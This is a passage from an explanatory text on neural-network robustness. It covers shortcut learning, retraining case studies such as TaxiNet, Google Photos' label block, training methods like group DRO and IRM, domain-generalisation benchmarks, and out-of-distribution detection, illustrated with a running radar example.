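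Li and colleagues also found an accidental shortcut in ImageNet. Many of its training pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark, and adding a transparent watermark to every test picture cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Retraining the last layer on repainted pictures, to reduce reliance on texture, made the watermark problem slightly worse, because the watermark now raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30. ImageNet has only 50 test pictures of cartons, so the difference is three pictures, and the UrbanCars results are much stronger evidence.

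*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains the effect with a simple model in which each cue adds to or subtracts from the score for the right answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car's body changes the score by 1, the background by 2 and the object by 2.5. If only the object is misleading, the total is 1 + 2 − 2.5 = 0.5, and the network is right. Once the network ignores the background, the total is 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, and it is wrong. The background was a shortcut, but on these pictures it helped offset another shortcut, the object.

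If both cues are misleading, the total rises from −3.5 to −1.5, so the network is still wrong, but by less. Alavi proves that in this model, removing more shortcuts never lowers accuracy on the worst group of inputs, although it can lower accuracy on other groups. The UrbanCars table fits this, since pictures with two misleading cues were the worst group under ordinary training, and each kind of resampling reduced their drop in accuracy.

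Alavi then tested the prediction on photographs of birds pasted onto land or water scenes, some with a watermark. Both the scene and the watermark usually matched the type of bird. Alavi removed a shortcut by replacing it at random in every training picture.

| Shortcuts removed | Only watermark misleading | Only background misleading | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 91.9% | 66.5% |
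| Background | 93.5% | – | 93.4% |
| Watermark | – | 86.2% | 85.8% |
| Both | – | – | 98.2% |

The losses here are small compared with the gain for the worst group, so an engineer would usually accept them. The losses were much larger in an experiment with eight artificial shortcuts added to pictures of cats and dogs. When Alavi removed four of the shortcuts, accuracy fell by 42.4 points on pictures where only some of the other four were misleading.

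Alavi also tested the effect of mistakes in the corrected examples. In the bird experiment that removed only the background shortcut, Alavi replaced the bird in 5% of the edited pictures with the wrong type but kept the old label. Accuracy on the worst group fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. Engineers who label failures in a hurry could therefore undo much of the benefit.

All of these experiments began with a list of shortcuts to measure. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that such tests mainly confirm that a model avoids the known shortcuts. They don't show that it now uses the features people care about.

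### TaxiNet and the runway

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu et al., 2020) describes how engineers at Boeing and two Californian universities carried out the whole process, from finding failures to retraining, on an experimental system that steers a taxiing aircraft. The system's neural network, TaxiNet, uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway centreline and its angle to that line. A hand-written controller uses these estimates to steer.

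The university team didn't know at first which images Boeing had used for training, so they had to find the gaps by testing. They ran the system more than 4,000 times in a flight simulator, varying the time of day, the clouds, the rain and the aircraft's starting position. The aircraft had to get within 1.5 metres of the centreline in 10 seconds and stay there until the 30-second run ended. It succeeded in 55.2% of runs and left the runway in 9.1%.

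The researchers then plotted performance against each condition they had varied. Three problems stood out:

- The system did badly in the early morning, when the light was dim.
- It veered off the runway between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along, where a second runway crosses and hides the painted markings.
- On clear afternoons, its performance rose and fell irregularly with the time of day.

The afternoon problem was the hardest to explain, because the runway was bright and easy to see. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's shadow appeared in the image shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. Clouds made the shadow much fainter. When the researchers repeated the clear-weather runs with shadows switched off in the simulator, the irregularity disappeared. This is much better evidence than a saliency map highlighting the shadow, because the researchers changed the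 suspected cause and observed the effect.

The failed runs all succeeded when they were repeated with the aircraft's true position in place of the network's estimates, so the fault lay in the network and not in the controller.

For retraining, the researchers collected new images from the same wide range of conditions as the tests, keeping each training set the same size as Boeing's. One set sampled the conditions at random, and another spread them more evenly. A third included more images from near the runway intersection and the start of the runway, where the network trained on the second set still did badly.

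| Training images | Successful runs | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| Varied conditions, sampled at random | 82% | 3.9% |
| Varied conditions, evenly spread | 83% | 0.6% |
| Varied conditions, with emphasis on the weak places | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the improvement came from training on images that covered the full range of conditions, before any extra images of a particular failure were added. This removed the dependence on the time of day and the clouds. Adding extra images of the intersection usually kept the aircraft on the runway there, but it still strayed several metres from the centreline. The network also got worse along the rest of the runway, because half of its training images now came from the 400 metres around the intersection.

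The scores probably overstate how well the retrained networks would do elsewhere, because the networks were trained and tested on the same simulated runway. Even on that runway, 14% of runs failed. Fremont and colleagues say this is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, and note that TaxiNet was a prototype that nobody intended to deploy.

### Forgetting

Retraining can make a network worse on inputs it already classifies correctly, because the same weights affect its output on many inputs. The damage is greatest when engineers continue training on the new examples alone, because the gradient then includes no old examples to correct weight changes that cause errors on them.

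The effect can be severe in the original radar model, without the extra ReLU. If the engineers train it further on the flock alone, with the constant still fixed at −3, each step changes the weights for strength, steadiness and speed in proportion to the flock's measurements, 2.0, 0.9 and 0.15. By the time the flock's log-odds reach −3.9, the weights have gone from 3, 3 and 0 to about −0.97, 1.21 and −0.30. For a typical aircraft, with 0.9 on every measurement, the weighted measurements now almost cancel out, and the probability the model gives of it being an aircraft drops from 0.917 to 0.045.

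The model now classifies nearly everything as a bird, a failure researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The weight for speed has also moved in the wrong direction and is now negative, so a faster echo counts as slightly stronger evidence of a bird.

The standard precaution is to keep the old examples in the mix or to train again from the start on everything. Fremont and colleagues found that this may not be enough. They took the version of TaxiNet trained on random conditions, which succeeded in 82% of runs, and trained it further on its old images plus 20% more. The result depended on where the extra images came from:

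| Extra images | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None (before further training) | 82% |
| More of the same varied conditions | 85% |
| Conditions in which the network often failed | 82% |
| The runway intersection only | 73% |

Adding images of the known failure made the system worse overall, while adding the same number of ordinary images made it better. Fremont and colleagues don't explain the drop, but one possible cause is forgetting, since the intersection images may have altered weights that the network needed on the rest of the runway. A test at the intersection alone could not have measured the damage elsewhere.

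### Blocking the answer

Sometimes a company removes the wrong answer instead of correcting the network. Google's Photos app, released in May 2015, labelled people's pictures by content. Soon after the release, Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer, found that it had grouped photos of him and a Black friend under "Gorillas". About two hours after he complained on Twitter, a Google engineer asked permission to examine his account data to find out how it had happened, according to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*. Google apologised, stopped using the label and said it was working on longer-term fixes.

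The block was still in place in 2018. For WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018), reporters searched 40,000 pictures that included many animals. Google Photos found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". Google confirmed that it was blocking those words. Searches for "baboon" and "orangutan" still worked.

Five years later, those searches failed too. The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023) describes a 44-picture test in which Google Photos found cats and kangaroos but no primates other than lemurs. A Google spokesman said the benefit of labelling monkeys and apes "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Apple's app behaved similarly, and Apple declined to comment.

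Two former Google employees told the newspaper that the training collection had too few photos of Black people, and that too few employees had tested the feature before its release. Dario Amodei, who had worked at Google, said in his 2016 interview with Conn that both the classifier and its training data were at fault. Google says it has since diversified its image collections, but because of the block, users can't tell whether the network has improved.

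The network can probably recognise gorillas. When reporters gave a picture of one to Google Lens, another of the company's image tools, it returned similar pictures of other gorillas but did not name the animal. Vicente Ordóñez, a computer vision researcher, suggested to the newspaper that Google and Apple might now be able to tell primates from people but did not want to risk another mistake.

Testing can hardly rule out that risk for a service with so many users. If a network makes no such mistake on three million relevant photos, engineers can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about one in a million. Blocking a label immediately guarantees that the service won't apply that one word. It also prevents anyone from searching for gorillas, but Margaret Mitchell, who worked with the Photos team after the incident, thought the block was worth that loss, at least for a while.

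But a block doesn't prevent related errors. In internal tests years later, Google's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals, and the company hurried to fix it before release, a person familiar with the incident told The New York Times. AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* recounts that in 2020 a Google image-labelling service labelled a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer "gun". Facebook made an error much like the original one when it asked viewers of a video of Black men whether they wanted more "videos about primates". It also responded by disabling the feature, according to WNYC's *Facebook Apologizes After Its AI Labels Black Men As 'Primates'* (2021).

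It is unclear whether Google still blocks searches for gorillas. The company has since added a search tool based on its Gemini models, and ARY News' *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature* reports that some users complain it struggles to find a monkey at the zoo. The cause could be the old block or just poor search. Google does still block other words, such as "cannabis", which returns no results in either the new search or the old one, according to Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026).

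### How many kinds of oddity are left

Engineers who keep retraining on new failures need to know whether they will run out. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the British codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives a simple answer:

share of future inputs that are of a type never seen ≈ number of types seen exactly once ÷ number of inputs logged

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the radar has logged 10,000 tracks, and experts have sorted them into types such as "single gull", "flock of geese" and "weather balloon". If 50 of the types appear only once, about 50 ÷ 10,000, or 0.5%, of future tracks will be of types that are not in the log. At 2,000 tracks a day, that is about ten a day.

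The formula works because each track in the log can be treated as if it were the next to arrive, with the other 9,999 as the log. Its type is missing from those 9,999 only if it was seen exactly once, which is true of 50 of the 10,000 tracks. So about 0.5% of new arrivals should also be of a type that the log lacks.

Retraining on the 50 rare tracks does not change this estimate, because it adds no new types to the log. Only more logging can lower it, and it may fall slowly. If 80 types have appeared only once by the time the log has doubled to 20,000 tracks, the estimate is still 0.4%, only a fifth lower than before.

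The estimate assumes that future tracks come from the same mix as past ones, so it doesn't account for a new kind of drone or a change in migration routes. It also depends on how finely the experts divide the types. If they count all flocks as one type, the starlings are not new, even though the patched model gets them wrong. A model also doesn't necessarily misclassify a new type. The original radar model classified a large airliner correctly, although its training data included none.

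### When retraining works

Retraining is most likely to work when failures recur and share a cause, and when engineers can collect many varied examples of them. TaxiNet's trouble with the time of day met all three conditions. The light changes similarly each day, the simulator could produce any hour and any cloud cover, and the failures came from the same gap in the training images. The problem at the intersection was harder to fix because the markings that the network relied on were hidden there, although this problem also recurred and the engineers could produce as many images of the intersection as they liked.

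The noise experiments by Geirhos and colleagues fit the same pattern. Salt-and-pepper noise is easy to generate in any amount, and networks trained on it handle that noise very well. This solves the engineers' problem if their camera always produces that kind of noise, but not if the next camera produces another kind.

In the radar model, a single flock of geese was a poor sample because it differed from the training aircraft in strength as well as speed. Adding large airliners would improve the data because only speed clearly separates them from the geese. Their strength and steadiness are almost the same, so the patch would give each airliner a loss of about 4.7, and training would not settle on it.

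Even then, the network might use speed only for very strong echoes and keep misclassifying the starlings. To prevent this, the engineers would need flocks and aircraft across the whole range of echo strengths, all equally steady. Retraining on those would probably produce something close to the speed model, which classifies the geese, the starlings and the airliner correctly. It would still mistake a slow helicopter for a bird, so the engineers would need helicopters in the data too.

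## Training methods aimed at the cause

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation, minimises the average loss over the training examples. A rule that fails only on a rare kind of echo barely raises that average. Several methods try to steer the network towards a better rule by changing what training minimises or which weights it adjusts.

### The worst group instead of the average

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, requires training examples sorted into groups. Engineers usually form the groups by combining the label with a suspected shortcut, so that "waterbird on land" is one group and "waterbird on water" another. Training then minimises the loss on whichever group has the highest loss:

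group DRO loss = maximum over groups g of (average loss on the examples in g)

The procedure keeps giving more weight to the groups with the highest loss. Engineers need the group labels only for training, because the finished network classifies new inputs without them.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) tested the method on Waterbirds, a set of pictures the researchers made by combining bird photographs with scenes of land or water. The scene usually matches the type of bird, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. The researchers measured accuracy on the worst of the four groups formed by bird type and scene.

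| Training settings | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Usual settings, trained to completion | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Training stopped early | 6.7% | 86.0% |

Under the usual settings, both networks classified every training picture correctly, including the 56 exceptions. The loss was then close to zero in every group, so group DRO had almost nothing left to reduce. On a set of celebrity faces, where the task was to recognise hair colour and the suspected shortcut was gender, both methods scored 41.1% on the worst group.

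A strong penalty or early stopping keeps the network from fitting every picture. Ordinary training then fits the rare groups poorly because they hardly affect the average loss. Group DRO can't do this because it minimizes the loss on whichever group is doing worst. With early stopping, group DRO's average accuracy on Waterbirds was 93.2%, compared with 97.3% for ordinary training under the usual settings.

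The result also depends on how engineers choose the groups. If the radar's groups were typical aircraft, single birds and geese, group DRO would favour the patched model over the speed model, because the patched model has the lower worst-group loss (0.09 against 0.12). Engineers would detect the patch only by adding another group, such as large airliners.

### Rules that hold in every environment

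Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) requires training data divided into environments, such as countries, hospitals or cameras, but nobody has to name the shortcut. A shortcut may predict the label better in some environments than in others, while the intended cue should work equally well in all of them. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) points out that engineers usually shuffle data from different sources together, which destroys the information about how the sources differ.

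In their example, a network has to tell cows from camels. In one country, 80% of the cow pictures show green pasture, and in another, 90% do. Suppose camels appear in the desert at the same rates, and each country supplies the same number of pictures of each animal. A network that looks only at the background and is trained on both countries' pictures together will learn that green means "cow" with 85% probability, or log-odds of 1.73. That estimate is overconfident in the first country and underconfident in the second.

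IRM measures the mismatch by calculating how quickly each country's loss would change if a factor w, currently 1, multiplied the log-odds. The gradient is about +0.087 in the first country and −0.087 in the second. Ordinary training adds the two, gets zero and leaves the rule as it is. IRM squares them first, so they can't cancel:

IRM loss = sum over environments of (average loss + λ × (gradient with respect to w)²)

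The constant λ determines how much stability matters compared with accuracy. Minimising the loss in the worst country instead can still favour an unstable cue, because under standard technical conditions, as Arjovsky and colleagues proved, it amounts to minimising some weighted average of the countries' losses.

IRM works only if the shortcut's reliability varies between environments. If engineers split the radar data by airport and every airport had recorded only ordinary aircraft and single birds, echo strength would look as stable as speed, and IRM would not favor the speed model.

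Even with suitable environments, a network that nearly satisfies the IRM condition may still fail on unfamiliar inputs. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that such a network can match the ideal stable rule on almost all of its training data, yet behave like an ordinarily trained network on most inputs from a sufficiently different environment, which are the inputs engineers would want the method for.

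### Retraining only the last layer

A network may already have learned the intended cue but give it too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. On mixed test pictures, its accuracy on the worst group was 38.4%. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, this accuracy rose to 94%, so the network could recognise the birds, but the background had usually overridden them.

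Deep feature reweighting keeps every layer of a trained network except the last. It replaces that layer with a new one trained on a small set of examples in which every group is equally common. This takes minutes even on a large image collection.

| Worst-group accuracy | Ordinary training | Group DRO | New last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| Hair colour of celebrities | 46.9% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
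| Whether two sentences agree | 65.9% | 77.7% | 74.7% |
| Toxic comments | 55.6% | 69.9% | 70.1% |

On Waterbirds, the new layer reduced average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the network made less use of backgrounds that usually help.

A new last layer can only use the information that the earlier layers pass to it. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on pictures with misleading textures, the share of decisions based on shape rather than texture rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. That is far below the 81% that Geirhos and colleagues reached by training the whole network on such pictures. If the earlier layers of a radar network discarded information about speed, retraining the last layer could not recover it.

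Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on medical data and found that it could help the worst group but still left the network susceptible to shortcuts. A balanced retraining set may also contain examples of a group that differ from those the network meets later. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports tests in which the make-up of the rare groups changed after training. When the mix of species changed in Waterbirds, most existing methods lost notable worst-group accuracy. On coloured digits, last-layer retraining performed substantially worse after the change.

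### What engineers have to know first

| Method | What goes in | What training minimises | What engineers must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Examples with a label and a group | Loss on the worst group | The suspected shortcut, and whether each training example has it |
| IRM | Examples divided by environment | Average loss plus a penalty for instability | A division in which the shortcut's reliability varies |
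| Last-layer retraining | A trained network and a small balanced set | Ordinary loss on the balanced set | The suspected shortcut, and whether each example in the small set has it |

To meet these requirements, engineers must first diagnose the shortcut. They can't label echoes by a shortcut they haven't noticed, and a saliency map may not reveal it. If they already knew that the radar model ignored speed, they could also collect slow, steady echoes and retrain as usual.

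Some methods try to infer the groups. Just Train Twice uses one network to find the examples that are probably exceptions, then gives them more weight when training a second. It reached 86.7% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds without group labels on the training pictures. However, it still used group labels on a separate set of pictures to choose the settings, and Kirichenko and colleagues note that nearly all methods for this problem do the same.

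Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, tested how much group labels matter. They trained more than 10,000 models using 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. Without group labels, they chose the settings with the best accuracy on the worst category, such as "waterbird", instead of on the worst group. This lowered accuracy by less than about two percentage points on average, so engineers can often tune a method without group labels.

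The gains depended on what had changed between training and use. Yang and colleagues kept the earlier layers fixed and trained the last layer on balanced data, then compared worst-group accuracy with ordinary training:

- When a shortcut was the main problem, accuracy rose by 8.1 points.
- When some categories were rare, it rose by 11.9 points.
- When some attributes, such as an unusual background, were rare, it didn't change.
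- When the test data had attributes that were missing from the training data, it fell by 0.4 points.

The original radar data contain no flocks, so the geese count as a missing attribute. Balancing can give rare examples more weight, but it can't help with examples nobody has collected.

Yang and colleagues also found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's answers for a category that are correct. A radar classifier tuned to recognise every flock of birds might therefore mislabel more aircraft as birds.

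### A comparison with careful ordinary training

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of methods for domain generalisation, which means training on several kinds of data, or domains, and performing well on an unseen one. They had tested the methods under different conditions, so the published scores were hard to compare. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) tested nine methods, including ordinary training, on seven image collections under the same conditions. They trained on all but one of a collection's domains and tested on the one left out, repeating this for each domain. In the PACS collection, for example, the domains are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. They tried 20 random choices of settings for each method and repeated the entire study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

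| Method | Average accuracy, settings chosen on training domains | Average accuracy, settings chosen on the hidden domain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 68.4% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 69.2% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 69.1% |

CORAL, which trains the network to produce features with similar statistics in every domain, had the best average when the researchers chose settings on the training domains, but it beat ordinary training by only 0.2 points. On four standard collections, their version of ordinary training exceeded the best previously published results. They credit this to a larger network, careful tuning and strong data augmentation (randomly cropping, flipping and recolouring the training pictures). They add that other methods might also improve with the same care.

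The settings mattered most on coloured digits, a test Arjovsky and colleagues designed for IRM, in which colour predicts the label differently in each domain. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings using data from the hidden domain, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. When they used only the training domains, the scores were 51.8% and 52.0%. IRM could learn a better rule, but the training data didn't show which settings would produce it. Engineers preparing for an unfamiliar input face the same problem, because they have no examples of it to tune on.

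Later comparisons have mostly agreed. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They conclude that specialised methods offer only marginal gains. This fits their results for recognising sentiment, where the best method scored 66.6% and ordinary training 65.6%. For diagnosing motor faults, however, the best method scored 78.2% and ordinary training 69.9%. The best method would also have been hard to predict. MBCD, for example, had the highest average on kitchen activities when the networks used video and sound, but came last on motor faults, below ordinary training. On motor faults, all the methods fell far short of the 99.9% accuracy of networks trained on the motors' actual operating conditions.

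*Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) found no alternative training objective that did significantly better overall than ordinary training, and several that did significantly worse in one of the two settings it tested. Some published gains have also shrunk when other researchers repeated the experiments. One method was reported to reach 56.4% accuracy on Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from different locations. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reproduced only 50.3%, compared with 49.0% for ordinary training.

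Small improvements seem possible. *Gradient-Guided Annealing for Domain Generalization* (2025) reports that adding its procedure to existing methods raised their scores by about 1% on average. But changing the network can help as much as changing the training objective. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), a specialised method raised average accuracy on four image collections from 59.8% to 61.9% with the standard ResNet-50. Ordinary training of a different network, DeiT-S, also gave 61.9%.

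### More varied data

Much larger gains have come from starting with a network already trained on a broad collection of data. With ordinary training, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's ResNet-50 averaged 85.7% accuracy on the hidden domains of PACS. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) trained a single new layer on features from CLIP, the model that learned from pictures and their captions, and three versions of CLIP averaged between 95.0% and 98.6%. The paper's specialised method added at most 0.1 points for the two larger versions.

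CLIP is much more robust than older classifiers, but it differs from them in several ways that could explain the gain. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) tested these possible causes separately. Replacing ImageNet pictures with pictures from another source, YFCC, changed robustness substantially. The number of pictures, the use of language and CLIP's loss function could not account for the large gain. The study concludes that the choice of training data matters most. Adding more pictures of the same kind would therefore probably not have the same effect.

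Researchers disagree about whether CLIP learns general rules that also work on new kinds of picture, or does well because its training data contain so many kinds that few test pictures are new to it. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) supports the second explanation, finding that CLIP does well on sketches and other artistic renditions largely because its training data include such pictures. If this is right, many standard tests of unfamiliar inputs use kinds of picture that CLIP has already seen.

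*Feature contamination* (2024) cites contrary evidence from a study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, in which CLIP stayed robust after the researchers removed unfamiliar-style examples from its training data. The two findings may be compatible, because removing the pictures most similar to those in a particular test could still leave plenty of other sketches for CLIP to learn from.

A controlled experiment suggests that both explanations are partly right. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) varied the mixture of picture styles and object categories in the training data while keeping the model and training process the same. Training on more varied styles helped the model handle new styles. But including a style did not always help the model recognise categories it had never seen in that style. For example, training on sketches of dogs and cars might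 not be enough for it to recognise a sketch of a cat.

For many purposes, it doesn't matter why a model classifies its inputs correctly. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark that the easiest way to classify cartoons is to collect some labelled cartoons, and a model that has seen a million of them will probably do well for whatever reason. The reason matters for inputs that nobody thought to collect. Tsotsos and Luo (2021) conclude from a thought experiment in *Probing the Effect of Selection Bias on Generalization* that a system may be unable to recover properties such as colour or viewing angle if its training data do not cover them well enough. They warn that the full list of relevant properties may be unknown.

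### Easy questions for the newest models

Today's leading AI models have learned from far more varied data than CLIP, but they still make mistakes that look absurd to people. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 short tasks that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The tasks form 136 families of four versions, which differ in names, wording or visual details but share the same underlying task. The researchers gave each model every task six times and used the results to estimate how often it would get a whole family right, with four tries at each version.

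| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct on all 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models got 96% to 98% of single tries right but averaged 85.8% on whole families. Some drop is inevitable, because one mistake in 16 tries fails a family. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes were spread at random, it would pass only about 70% of families. It does better because its mistakes are concentrated on about 2% of the tasks, which it gets wrong almost every time. Asking this model again would rarely reveal or correct an error.

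Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, mostly through misjudged positions and directions or miscounted objects. Longer reasoning did little to reduce these errors. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased the share of families passed from 55.1% to 97.5% in mathematics and symbol manipulation, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% in vision. Reasoning can catch a calculation mistake, but it may not help if the model has misread the picture.

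In 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one it was asked. For instance, the researchers changed a crucial detail in a well-known riddle, but its familiar wording acted much like a shortcut, and the model gave the textbook answer.

The failures also tended to be narrow. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any mistake had mistakes on only one of the four versions. If the models had lacked the underlying skill, they should have failed on the other versions too. Different models often failed on the same version. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models got the same version wrong at least once, and that version accounted for 78 of the family's 89 failed tries. Broad training has therefore not made the models equally reliable on tasks that look almost identical to people.

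It is less clear that unfamiliarity caused these errors. Kelly and colleagues wrote new tasks, but a new picture of mugs may still resemble pictures in a model's training data. They also kept only tasks that at least one of several earlier models had failed, so the scores don't show how often the newest models fail in everyday use. Individual volunteers also made mistakes, getting the original task in each family right 90.8% of the time, and the researchers did not test whether the same person would succeed repeatedly.

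The exam also provides little information about confidence. Kelly and colleagues examined cases in which the models had gone wrong. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of their cases, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. The researchers did not check how often the models hedged when they were right, so a user can't tell from these figures whether hedging is a useful warning.

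## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and declining to answer

A classifier can decline to answer, which engineers call abstention. If the radar system could detect that an echo is unlike its training data, it could leave the echo unclassified and pass it to a person or a fallback system. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) describes detecting unfamiliar inputs and then abstaining as the simplest way to deal with them. The system would only need to detect that the echo from the flock is unfamiliar, without identifying the birds as geese.

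An OOD detector scores each input and flags it if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. Engineers can set the threshold using only familiar data, for instance by choosing one that accepts 95% of ordinary echoes. It is harder to find a score that separates ordinary echoes from strange ones nobody has collected.

### Confidence and energy

The simplest detector flags an input when the classifier's own confidence is low:

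confidence score = largest softmax probability

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed this score as a starting point for later methods to improve on. They knew the probabilities were misleading if taken at face value, since their digit classifier had an average confidence of 91% on random noise. But a randomly chosen digit still got a higher score than a randomly chosen noise image 90% of the time.

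This detector fails on the flock. A threshold of 0.9 accepts typical aircraft, which score 0.917, but it also accepts the flock, which scores 0.997. Any threshold high enough to reject the flock would also reject every typical aircraft.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, replaced confidence with a quantity called energy:

energy = −log(sum of e^(logit) over all the listed categories)

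The detector treats inputs with low energy as familiar. Unlike softmax probabilities, energy depends on the overall level of the logits. Softmax gives the same probabilities for the logit pairs (5.7, 0) and (−50, −55.7), but their energies are about −5.7 and 50.

In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs had a confidence of 1.0 on a familiar picture and 0.99 on a house number. The energy scores were much easier to tell apart, at −11.19 and −7.11. The researchers then tested both scores on six collections of unfamiliar images, using thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar ones. On average, the confidence threshold accepted 51.0% of the unfamiliar images, and the energy threshold accepted 33.0%. However, energy ranked pictures of textures less accurately than confidence did.

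Energy does not identify the flock as unfamiliar either. The radar model's log-odds determine only the difference between its two logits, so suppose the logits are plus and minus half the log-odds. A typical aircraft then has an energy of −1.29 and the flock has a lower energy of −2.85, which makes the flock look more familiar than the aircraft. This happens because the flock's strong echo lowers the energy as it raises the model's confidence.

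### Distance from the training data

Other detectors ignore the classifier's answer and measure how far an input lies from the training examples. They usually measure this in the network's internal features, the numbers that the second-to-last layer passes to the last. One common choice is the Mahalanobis distance:

distance² = minimum over categories c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Here z is the list of features for the new input, μ_c is the average list for category c, and Σ records how much the features vary and how they vary together. If the features vary independently, the formula measures how many standard deviations each one is from its average and combines these distances by Pythagoras' theorem.

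*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) uses the distance to the k-th closest training example instead, after scaling every list of features to length one. This makes no assumption about the shape of the data. However, because of the scaling, doubling all of an input's features does not change its measured familiarity.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the strength and steadiness of training aircraft vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. A Mahalanobis threshold of 3 would flag only about 1% of ordinary aircraft. It would flag the flock, whose strength of 2.0 is 11 standard deviations above the aircraft average. But it would also flag the large airliner, whose strength of 2.1 is 12 standard deviations above the average. The model classifies the airliner correctly, so abstaining would lose a correct answer.

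The test doesn't flag the starlings because it uses the same two features as the model, which put them only 2.2 from the average aircraft. If the starlings' speed is 0.15, like that of the geese, a test that also measured speed would put them at 7.8 and flag them. Likewise, a detector built on a network's internal features can't use information that the network has discarded.

### Disagreement between networks

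The fourth approach trains several networks separately and checks whether they agree. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) argued for ensembles as a practical way to estimate uncertainty. One measure of disagreement uses entropy, which is zero for a certain answer and, with two categories, one bit for an even split:

disagreement = entropy of the average probabilities − average of each network's entropy

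Subtracting the second term removes the uncertainty that each network reports by itself. What remains is the uncertainty about which network to believe.

The strength-and-steadiness model and the speed model fit the same training data, so they make a natural ensemble. They give typical aircraft the same probability, so their disagreement is zero. On the flock, one gives 0.997 and the other 0.11, so the average is 0.55 and the disagreement is 0.73 bits. The table assumes that the airliner's speed is 0.9.

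| Echo | Confidence (flag if low) | Energy (flag if high) | Distance (flag if high) | Disagreement in bits (flag if high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical aircraft | 0.917 | −1.29 | 0 | 0 |
| Flock of geese | 0.997 | −2.85 | 11.0 | 0.73 |
| Flock of starlings | 0.94 | −1.42 | 2.2 | 0.58 |
| Large airliner | 0.998 | −3.08 | 12.0 | 0.04 |

The ensemble flags both flocks and accepts the airliner, but only because its members happened to learn different rules. If they had all started training with weights near zero, they would have learned the equal-weights rule and misclassified the flock, and there would have been no disagreement to detect. The same happens if the training data favour a shortcut and every member learns it.

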